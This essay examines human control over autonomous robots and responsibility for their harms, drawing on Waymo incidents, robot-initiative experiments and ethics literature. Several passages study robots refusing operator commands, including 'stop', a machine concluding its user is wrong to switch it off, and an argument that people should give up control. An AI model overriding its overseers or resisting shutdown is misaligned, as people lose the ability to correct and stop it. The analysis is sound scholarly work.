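### Conditions the user has never met

Users learn from experience how a robot behaves in the conditions they have seen. The household user might know that the robot can get past one shopping bag, but not that it gives up when there are five.

Waymo had a similar gap in its experience of power cuts. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars got past more than 7,000 dark lights, but so many asked for confirmation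 at once that some answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A simple queue shows why small outages gave no warning. Suppose the assistants can together answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and a car that requests help after ten minutes will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times during the December power outage in San Francisco, according to company data that a city supervisor cited at a hearing (The Voice of San Francisco). Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher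 spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, found that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right for each car individually, since stopping to request help is sensible when a car is uncertain how to proceed. But the cars' policy relied on someone being free to answer, and testing one car at a time would not have shown what happens when no one is.

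### A policy that changes

A school bus driver controls traffic indirectly by turning on flashing red lights and extending a stop arm, and the law requires other drivers to stop and wait. These signals work on a driverless car only if the car's policy includes the right response, and new software can change that response without the bus driver knowing.

In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would, in some circumstances, set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The recall covered more than 3,000 driving systems. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault affected software from the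 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. These dates suggest that the August release introduced the fault. If so, a bus driver who had watched Waymo's cars wait properly in the spring would have had good evidence of how the earlier software behaved, but the August release had since changed that behaviour.

Outsiders also had difficulty judging whether the repair worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four violations in Austin, Texas, after the update, out of at least two dozen in all. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*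 (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles almost a year later, on 9 November 2026. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, describes the inquiry as a test of whether the recall worked.

Four violations do not show that the cars are worse than people. Waymo told CBS that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. A fair comparison would need the number of buses each group met. But a faulty software release can give thousands of cars the same fault at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

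A robot that learns can change without any update. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, point out that nobody can completely predict what such a machine will do, because its designers specify a measure of success and the machine works out the behaviour. The user's own success could cause the change. Suppose the household robot learns where dirt collects. After the user has spent a month sending it to the kitchen by shutting the other doors, the kitchen is always clean, so the robot learns to skip it and shutting the doors no longer works.

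### Mistaking what the robot is doing

A robot may look the same in two modes but respond differently in each, as the household robot does when dirty contacts put it in low-power mode. The user then chooses an intervention that would have worked in the other mode.

A stopped car can mislead people in this way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car had sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and was waiting for the answer, but anyone watching could reasonably have assumed that it was waiting for the children to board. The assistant replied "No", and the car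 drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped correctly by itself, but the remote assistant was wrong about the bus. Because the assistant could influence what the car did next, this mistake led to the outcome that remote assistance should have prevented. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered as they did.

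In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he doesn't know whether Waymo's system keeps moving safely, pulls over somewhere safe or pauses where it is while it waits for assistance. A bus driver without his expertise has little chance of knowing which of these a particular car is doing.

### Corrections that come too late

To correct a robot, a person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and get the robot to respond before the harm occurs, and there may be little time. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. A car at that speed covers about 7.6 metres a second, so it would have travelled about 15 metres if an assistant had taken two seconds to see the student and react.

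The remote assistant acted only after the impact, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. A faster assistant would not have solved the problem, because the car has to brake for pedestrians by itself. People can influence such events only in advance, for example by making the car drive more slowly near schools, much as the household user has to pick up the wine glass before the robot starts.

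### Attention, and a robot that stops obeying

Supervisors sometimes have enough time to intervene but are not paying attention. The longer a robot works without trouble, the less reason its supervisor has to keep watching, and other work can also distract them. Even watching may not be enough, since some drivers of partly automated cars watched the road and still failed to stop the car. One remedy is a robot that acts when its supervisor doesn't, but such a robot may also act against instructions.

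Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, tested such a robot with ten students, who each played the leader of a team exploring a planet. The students searched a room for boxes of a certain colour and solved the multiplication problems inside. At the same time, they gave spoken commands to a robot on a screen. The robot had to find a spot with a good signal and transmit their results within four minutes, or the whole run failed. The students believed the robot was real, but it was a simulation. A hidden assistant typed their commands so that the students would not mistake poor speech recognition for disobedience.

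Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed commands and three with one that could also act on its own initiative. The second robot ranked its goals by a simple rule:

priority = importance × urgency

Following commands was one of these goals, and its priority was constant. In the published settings, that priority was 600, while the priority of transmitting the data started at zero and rose by about 3.07 a second, so transmitting took priority over following commands after about 196 seconds. The robot could also start looking for a better signal after 150 seconds. When it refused a command, it apologised and gave the reason.

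| Average per student | Only followed commands | Could act on its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| "Made its own decisions", from 1 to 9 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| "Disobeyed my commands", from 1 to 9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| "Was cooperative", from 1 to 9 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

The second robot refused commands from nine of the ten students, yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the first. They had less control over its movements near the end of each run but were far more likely to get the outcome the researchers had told them to aim for. The differences in correct answers and cooperativeness could be due to chance.

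Schermerhorn and Scheutz take the drop in commands as a sign that the students had more attention to spare. This is weak evidence, because the robot could operate on its own for the last 90 of the 240 seconds and so needed fewer commands then.

The students also had little reason to object, because the robot shared their mission. A leader who decided that one more box was worth a failed transmission could not have made the robot wait, and would have failed the different-goal test. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to study robots whose initiatives harm the team, and they suspected that people might be less tolerant of a disobedient robot in the same room.

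### Operator and robot competing for control

The robot in that experiment had correct information about what the team wanted. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) found that a robot and its operator can struggle for control when the robot takes over because of a wrong estimate of what the operator wants. Operators could drive a robot with a joypad or let it navigate to a chosen point by itself, and could switch between the two by pressing a button. In the mixed-initiative version, a program could also switch in either direction.

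The program compared the robot's speed, s_R, with the speed that an ideal planner would choose on the way to the goal, s_E. It smoothed the difference to ignore brief pauses:

e = s_E − s_R
Eₜ = 0.06eₜ + 0.94Eₜ₋₁

Suppose the robot has been keeping up with the planner and then gets stuck, so that the error, e, jumps from 0 to 0.1 metres per second. The smoothed error, E, is 0.006 after one reading and takes 20 readings to pass 0.07, roughly where the program begins to treat it as large. The program then changes who is in charge, unless the robot is reversing, because an operator who reverses may be getting out of a tight spot.

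In a simulated maze, sixteen people finished in 374 seconds on average when the program could also switch, compared with 419 seconds when only they could. However, they had done the runs without the program's help seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run.

The results were less encouraging when 12 people drove a real robot around a university building in Birmingham. They had to find hazard signs and victims of an imaginary disaster. Toy meerkats represented survivors and teddy bears represented the dead. The search took 366 seconds with the joypad alone, 328 when the operator could switch control modes, and 350 when the program could switch them as well. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant.

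The operators and the program now interfered with each other. An average run had 15.08 switches of control, compared with 9.08 when only the operator could make them. The program made 3.42 of these, so the operators made about 11.7, more than they had made without its help. Some had driven closer to a sign to read it, or were struggling to squeeze past a box that was not on the map. The program classed their slow progress as trouble and handed control to the robot, and they took it back. Many said they generally trusted the program but found it intrusive and felt they could not drive freely.

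Telling operators which mode the robot is in does not help much if the robot keeps choosing the wrong one. Chiou and colleagues report confusion as control went back and forth, even though an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced each switch the program made.

The more often the program intervened, the longer the search took (a correlation of 0.68). The struggle for control may have slowed people down, but the program may also have intervened more often for people who were already slow. Chiou and colleagues suggest that a better program would predict where the operator wants to go, give its reason before taking over, and let an operator who is in the middle of a manoeuvre refuse the takeover. The 2009 robot did explain its refusals, which may be part of why the students put up with them.

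### Should people want less control?

Some philosophers think the benefits of a robot's autonomy justify losing control over it. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, starts from the observation that designers can't anticipate everything a robot will meet outside a laboratory or factory. A robot that looks up its response in a list of situations fails when it meets one that is not listed. To succeed in such situations, a robot has to pursue its goals flexibly, without a script.

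Like Castelfranchi, Müller treats autonomy as a relation in which one agent is autonomous from another to the degree that it pursues its goals without the other's input. He infers that the more autonomous a robot is from its makers and users, the less they control it and the harder it is to predict. But he expects people to gain more than they lose, because they are already good at dealing with agents whose goals they can recognise. He concludes that people should stop trying to control such robots and learn to interact with them instead.

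The opposing view is that nobody can control what they cannot foresee, because a good result would be luck. Wright and Sparks trace the worry about keeping intelligent machines under control to the difficulty of predicting machines that learn.

This argument is sound only if the user can't foresee the outcome. A robot that looks for uncleaned floor may take a different route to the kitchen every day, so its flexibility can make its results easier to predict even when it makes its path harder to predict.

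Müller's claim that more autonomy means less control depends on whether shutting a door counts as input from the user. If it does, the household robot is less autonomous from its user than it looks. If it doesn't, the robot can be fully autonomous from the user, in Müller's sense, while the user steers it by shutting doors.

Making a robot more flexible can weaken indirect control. Suppose a user keeps a robot out of the study by shutting the door. The robot's sensors can't distinguish a door the user has shut from one that a draught has blown shut. If an engineer teaches the robot to open doors so that draughts don't interrupt its work, the user can no longer keep it out this way. To regain control, the user needs a signal that the robot won't treat as an obstacle to overcome, such as a floor marker or a spoken request. This supports Müller's view that more flexible robots need more interaction.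 But the interaction is a means of control, not a replacement for it, since the user still wants the robot to stay out.

There is little evidence that people find such interaction easy. In the 2009 experiment, the ten students rated the robot that took the initiative as easier to interact with, by 7.2 to 4.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may also not trust a flexible robot when it would be most useful. Müller blames the poor response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster partly on the absence of autonomous robots. According to Chiou and colleagues, the robots there had some autonomous abilities, but people operated them entirely by remote control because they did not trust those abilities.

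After the San Francisco outage, Waymo gave its cars more flexibility by sending them information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of stalled cars, but it should also give people fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Whether the change improves control over the outcome depends on how often the assistants are right when the car is wrong, and whether they can answer in time. In Austin, the assistant had enough time but gave the wrong answer.

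### Being able to stop the robot

People who can't steer a robot may still hope to stop it. In a letter listing 19 incidents, the Austin school district asked Waymo not to run its cars while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had complied or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBS News. People who wanted the cars stopped had to ask Waymo, which could have stopped them at any time.

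Stopping a robot does not always restore control over the outcome. During the San Francisco outage, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, but many had already stopped in the road, where they caused much of the trouble. Smith argues that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state, so that halting in a traffic lane would not qualify.

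A robot might also have a reason to resist being stopped, if stopping would prevent it from reaching its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Wright and Sparks explain that such a machine always has some incentive to seek guidance, and so to let people switch it off. Because people sometimes want bad things, Wright and Sparks think this doesn't go far enough and would prefer machines that can judge which goals are worth pursuing. But such a machine might also conclude that its user is wrong to switch it off.

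The robot in the 2009 experiment was far simpler, but it could refuse commands, including "stop", because obeying was only one of its goals. A user who wants the final say over whether a robot runs needs a switch that works whatever the robot's goals are, for example by cutting the power to its motors. If the robot were a car in the middle of a junction, the user would also need a way to move it.

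## Is indirect control enough to make the user responsible?

A user who takes credit when the robot cleans the kitchen may also be responsible if it causes an accident on the way there. Suppose the flatmate's elderly mother is visiting. The user shuts the bedroom and study doors before leaving for work, so that afternoon the robot heads down the hall to the kitchen. The mother trips over it in the hall and breaks her wrist. The user sent the robot down the hall, even though the user didn't choose the exact turn that put it in front of her.

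"Responsible" can mean different things here. The mother might blame the user, expect an explanation and an apology, or want somebody to pay for the taxi to the hospital. A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame, so an argument about one kind of responsibility may not apply to the others.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody has enough control over certain learning machines to be responsible for what the machines do. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. It describes what the machine does in normal use, so the operator can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them, while the manufacturer is responsible for faults. The same division applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. People who burn their house down with a candle are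 responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways its manual doesn't describe without being faulty. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robotic pet, that tries different ways of walking. It learns that galloping makes its battery last longer, and one day it runs into a small child. The parents could not have learned from the manual that it might gallop, because no programmer wrote that behavior. The manufacturer could not have removed all such mistakes in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

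The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning in use.
3. Nobody has enough control over behaviour that they cannot predict.
4. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines a responsibility gap as a case where no person is responsible for what a machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. The machine must be able to pursue goals but unable to be responsible itself. This definition excludes harms such as those from a landslide, where nobody is to blame and there is no puzzle about why. A robot that knocks someone over could create a gap, because people would ask a hired cleaner who did the same to explain.

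Indirect control is a reason to doubt the second and third premises, but not the first, because a user can often foresee a result without foreseeing the movements that produce it. If the robotic pet can't open doors, parents can prevent a collision by shutting it in the study while their child plays in the hall, even if they don't know whether it will gallop.

Matthias argues that reliability statistics can't settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best possible performance, he says, that doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't go wrong. But responsibility doesn't require such a guarantee. Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who chooses to use a device they know to be dangerous and random can be responsible for the harm it does. They couldn't have predicted the harm, but they knew they were risking it.

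Matthias also observes that as programmers lose influence over a learning machine, its surroundings gain influence. This should help users who steer robots by arranging the surroundings. But he thinks that usually nobody can predict or control the surroundings, because they include so many people and situations. This is more true of a lift in an office tower than of a flat, although an unexpected visitor to the flat is the kind of situation he means.

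The argument still works for harms that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the household robot had always moved slowly down the hall, but learned last week that crossing it at full speed saves power. A user who had no way of knowing this may have had no control over the injury, despite having excellent control over which room got cleaned. So the argument fails as a general claim about learning machines, but indirect control can still leave a responsibility gap for a particular outcome.

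### Tracking the relevant reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to specify the kind of control that would prevent such gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and means the degree and kind of human control that responsible use requires. They extend the idea of guidance control from a person's own conduct to a system of people and machines. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

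A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It doesn't have to understand the reasons, but a good record alone does not show that it responds to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but only by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a robot that has never tripped a visitor may simply never have run while visitors were there.

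In the accident, the relevant reason was the mother's safety. If she had been out, the robot could have gone down the hall without risk to her. Since she was in, it should have stayed at its charging station. It would have set off in either case, so it did not track this reason.

The user could have changed this without changing the robot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a driverless vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has its own lane. Similarly, the user could have checked the mother's plans each morning and scheduled the robot for when she was out. The robot would still have had no information about her, but the arrangement as a whole would have responded to her being at home, unless she changed her plans later in the day.

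The result can also depend on who is using the robot. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high is useful to a crew who know about the error, but misleads a new crew. If the user knows that the robot doesn't detect feet until it touches them, but the flatmate doesn't know this, the robot may track the mother's safety when the user prepares the flat but not when the flatmate does.

Tracking doesn't ensure that anyone's reasons are good. A commander may have meaningful human control over an indiscriminate weapon that he deliberately uses for an unlawful attack, and a user may have the same control over the robot when she sends it into the hall to trip the mother.

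Wood (2026) thinks the condition is too strict for machines. He imagines an office thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, although a colleague with a medical condition is coming and could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat has failed to track an important moral reason, but Wood says the owner still controls it and has simply forgotten the colleague. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally.

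The disagreement is partly about the word "control". Wood is right that a careless person shouldn't be able to escape blame by pointing out that the machine did not track their reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can still blame the owner for leaving the thermostat in a state where it would ignore the colleague. Their condition is more useful before an accident, when the household user should apply it by asking whether anything in the arrangement would respond if the mother were at home.

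### Tracing the harm to a person who understood

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must both understand the robot's dangers and accept responsibility for them. Suppose the robot's engineers know that it can't detect feet, but don't feel responsible for the danger because they assume that users will keep it away from people. The user accepts responsibility for what happens in the flat, but believes that the robot will stop for people because it has always turned away from chair legs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split of knowledge and responsibility between programmers and military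 commanders, and they count it as a real responsibility gap.

One way to close the gap is to ask what people should have found out earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Users of an autonomous system likewise have a duty to check whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot should find out before take-off how the collision avoidance system behaves, because there will be no time in an emergency. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

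If the household robot came with a leaflet clearly warning users to keep it away from people who are unsteady on their feet, the user could have understood the danger, even if they threw the leaflet away. If the manufacturer promised on the box that the robot would avoid people, the manufacturer is more likely to be responsible. The same is true if the manufacturer released an update that made the robot faster and told nobody. Being able to steer a robot by opening and closing doors therefore doesn't make the user to blame for everything it does.

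### Humans and robots as collaborators

Nyholm thinks many people see responsibility gaps because they picture robots as acting alone. He compares two children. One plays with her toys while her parents watch, and the other rakes leaves because his parents asked him to. Parents supervise both children, but only the raking is a collaboration, because it serves a goal the parents set. A collaborator can do most of the work without taking on most of the responsibility. For example, if an adult gets a child to carry the gun in a bank robbery, and stands by to give orders if necessary, people will blame the adult.

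Nyholm compares self-driving cars and military robots to the child who rakes leaves. People give the robots goals, supervise them, and stop or alter them if the results are unsatisfactory. The question is then usually which of these people is responsible, and two companies answered it differently after accidents in 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, the company said, "We clearly bear some responsibility". When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the man in the car died, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

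Nyholm finds Tesla's approach reasonable if the person in the car is supervising it and would take over when needed. If the company monitors the car and updates it to drive as the company prefers, he thinks the engineers become more important. But Tesla's statement that the customer is in control doesn't show that the customer actually was. That depends on what an attentive person could have done in the seconds available.

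Nyholm suggests several questions for finding out who is responsible. The table applies them to the accident in the hall.

| Question | Answer in the household case |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the robot? | The user from day to day, but nobody at four o'clock |
| Who can start or stop it? | The user sets the start time, and anyone at home can switch it off |
| Whose preferences decide how it drives? | Mostly the manufacturer's |
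| Who is best placed to watch it? | Whoever is at home, perhaps only the mother |
| Who has a general understanding of how it works? | The user knows its habits and the manufacturer knows its program |

The answers point to different people, and Nyholm doesn't say how to weigh them. He suggests that in a case like this, the user sets the goal and the manufacturer determines the means. On that view, the user is mostly responsible for sending the robot down the hall while the mother was at home, and the manufacturer is mostly responsible for how the robot behaves when it runs into a foot. He also accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people could no longer stop or update a robot.

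The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that people can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They worry instead about control gaps, in which a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable. On this view, reducing the risk comes before assigning blame. If a robot can knock over an elderly woman, somebody should slow it down, whether or not anyone would deserve blame for her injuries. But a control gap also gives the victim reason to ask who failed to close it, which raises the question of responsibility again.

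### Controlling a risk

Commanders are often responsible for actions they neither perform nor choose in detail. Himmelreich asks whether this could be true of a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. In the example, the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them.

He gives a sufficient condition for control. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order they can give such that:

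- if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A commander who orders a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound meets this condition. The commander of the patrol does not control the bombing of these soldiers, because the drone might have chosen other targets or none in similar situations. But without the commander's order, there would have been no danger of a bombing. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk of harm but not the particular harm.

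He supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A person with good intentions can also be answerable for a risk. If a mountain rescue commander sends a team after an injured climber, and the climber and one rescuer die, the commander has to explain the decision, even if it was right. Whether the commander also deserves blame depends on things like the evidence they had and whether they were reckless.

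The household user controls the mother's risk of tripping in this sense, because the robot runs only if they schedule it. They should be able to explain why they scheduled it to run during her visit. Himmelreich limits his claim to people who had a real choice about using the machine. A tenant whose landlord sets the schedule would therefore not have to explain why the robot was running, though they might have to explain why they opened the mother's door.

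This shows that somebody is answerable, but the condition is easy to meet. Once the drone is on patrol, it either bombs something or doesn't, so controlling that outcome amounts to controlling whether the drone flies. Careless and careful users both control whether the robot runs, but they differ in how much risk they allow. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 in 500 if the robot runs while the mother is walking about, and 1 in 5,000 if it runs during her nap with her door shut. A user who could have shut her door or changed the time is more responsible than one who could only switch the robot on. Indirect control therefore adds to a person's responsibility mainly by giving them precautions they could have taken.

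Military law has a similar doctrine, called command responsibility. Superiors can be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The household user's position is closely parallel with respect to knowledge and precautions. But the doctrine assumes that subordinates can commit crimes and that their superiors can punish them, and neither is true of robots. It therefore gives more support for requiring users to take precautions than for convicting them when a robot does harm.

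### Limits set in advance

Wood defends control by precaution even for weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. He argues that people can make such a weapon an extension of their will by limiting in advance what it can do. Some limits are physical. For example, a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building. Other limits concern where and when the weapon operates, or what its sensors must detect before it attacks.

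His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night, when the farmers are at home but the enemy's tanks are still out. This makes the weapon unlikely to encounter a tractor, even though it is no better at recognising one. The user does the same by running the robot while the mother is out.

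Some risk will remain, but Wood argues that people accept such risk with other weapons. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without controlling where every fragment goes. But control requires competence. Someone who sets limits on a machine without knowing what it mistakes for a target hasn't made it an extension of their will.

The legal and ethical scholar Kate Devitt proposes a more formal version, modelled on the advance directives in which patients say what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, while they had time to deliberate, commanders would authorise what an autonomous system may do when it has to act too quickly, or over too long a period, for anyone to follow. This would leave a record of who decided what, which should make responsibility easier to trace. But when a patient's directive doesn't cover a situation,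 a doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted. A machine that only checks whether its conditions are met can't do this, so the people who write its directive have to foresee much more.

Wood assumes that people have ultimate control over the machine's program, and he says that this rules out systems that learn while in use. He also thinks that weapons of that kind probably shouldn't be deployed. So he doesn't show how anyone could control the robots that worried Matthias. He would avoid the responsibility gap by not using them, whereas Matthias thought that society could not do without them. Wood's assumption seems to rule out even his own example of a learning thermostat, if it goes on learning in the office.

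The restriction suggests checking whether a limit on a household robot depends on anything the robot might learn. If it doesn't, the limit stays effective as the robot learns. A locked door is therefore safer than a plan that relies on the robot always moving slowly along the hall.

### The case for live oversight

Many critics of autonomous weapons think limits set in advance are not enough and want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Human Rights Watch, which Wood quotes, wants people to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations".

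Limits set in advance can exclude only the dangers that somebody foresaw. Soldiers may surrender after the launch, and farmers may work through the night to get the harvest in before a storm. A person watching could respond to such events without having foreseen them. The laws of war also require judgements about particular situations, such as whether the people near a target are fighting, and whether the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. A commander can't make these judgements at launch if the answers depend on who is there an hour later.

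Live oversight also lets people stop a weapon after one mistake. Without it, a weapon that confuses bulldozers with tanks may attack every bulldozer it finds, but a person watching could call it off after the first.

Some people, including representatives of the Holy See, hold that it is wrong in itself to leave a decision about a human life to a machine, however accurate the machine is. Wood replies that machines don't decide anything and only carry out processes that people have set in motion. This corrects the wording of the objection more than its substance, because a person could still die without anybody having considered whether they should. Someone who finds this intolerable will want a human being to consider each case.

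The opponents of a strict requirement have good arguments too. Matthias notes that nobody can supervise a machine that acts too fast or has information that its operator lacks. His example is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in remote areas. Requiring an expert to confirm each result would defeat the system's purpose, because it is meant for places with no expert. Wood adds that a strict requirement would forbid missile defences, which have to react at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a person's presence ensures control, since the person might only press a button whenever a light comes on.

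Wood even thinks that a person who approves each action can have less control than a commander who uses their judgement to plan a mission carefully and then releases the weapon. Military decision-support systems, for example, recommend targets and leave the choice to a human, who may come to accept whatever the system suggests instead of judging for themselves.

Watching a robot prevents more accidents if the person watching is attentive. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that precautions have reduced the chance of an accident to 1 in 1,000 per run, and the robot runs 300 times. The chance of at least one accident is about 26%. It falls to about 3% if someone watches every run and prevents nine accidents in ten, but only to 21% if they are bored and prevent two in ten.

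These points show that oversight is sometimes impossible and often disappointing, but not that it is useless where people can do it well. Being unable to supervise a machine also doesn't make it acceptable to use it unsupervised, because people can decide not to use it. Missile defences suit Wood's argument because an incoming missile leaves little to deliberate about, but there is more to deliberate about when a weapon hunts for fighters in a town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a last-minute human decision in principle, but they thought in 2018 that robots which started attacks unsupervised in such places would not be under meaningful human control, because the robots couldn't track the relevant reasons.

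In the flat, whether the robot needs watching depends on who is at home. Nobody has to watch it clean empty rooms. While the mother is there, the user could ask the flatmate to watch it, or could run it only when she goes out. If neither is possible, the user can still leave the robot off, and would find it hard to justify running it before she has gone home.

### Direct and indirect controls in policy

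Mikolaj Firlej and Araz Taeihagh studied United States policy on autonomous weapons and vehicles in 2020 and found that it used both direct and indirect human controls in each field. An operator who can shut a system down directly controls whether it runs, while testing, training and restrictions on where it may operate are indirect controls.

Weapons policy has changed less since then than the technology has. In 2023 the Department of Defense replaced its directive on autonomous weapons but kept the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The passages that Wood quotes call for systems that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on their status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The tracing condition requires this understanding, while the feedback and the off switch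 make live intervention possible. None of these provisions requires a person to approve each attack.

International negotiators have moved towards similar language. By 2025, a draft by a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Under the draft, the effects of these weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them, and the weapons should operate under a responsible chain of command. Wood thinks the new wording keeps the underlying idea. The wording also leaves open the dispute about live oversight, since each side can say that its preferred form of control suits the context.

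Road vehicles have moved further away from direct control by the person inside. In 2022 the federal safety regulator adapted its occupant protection rules to cars built without a steering wheel. Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall was also a form of indirect control, because it changed the cars' software instead of returning control to a human driver.

The American weapons directive assumes trained operators who understand the system, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi needs no training and can reasonably leave the driving to the company. The owner of a household robot has no operator training and no company staff on call, but does decide when the robot runs and which doors are open. The owner can fairly be held responsible for those decisions only if the manufacturer tells them what the robot can't detect and when an update has changed how it moves.
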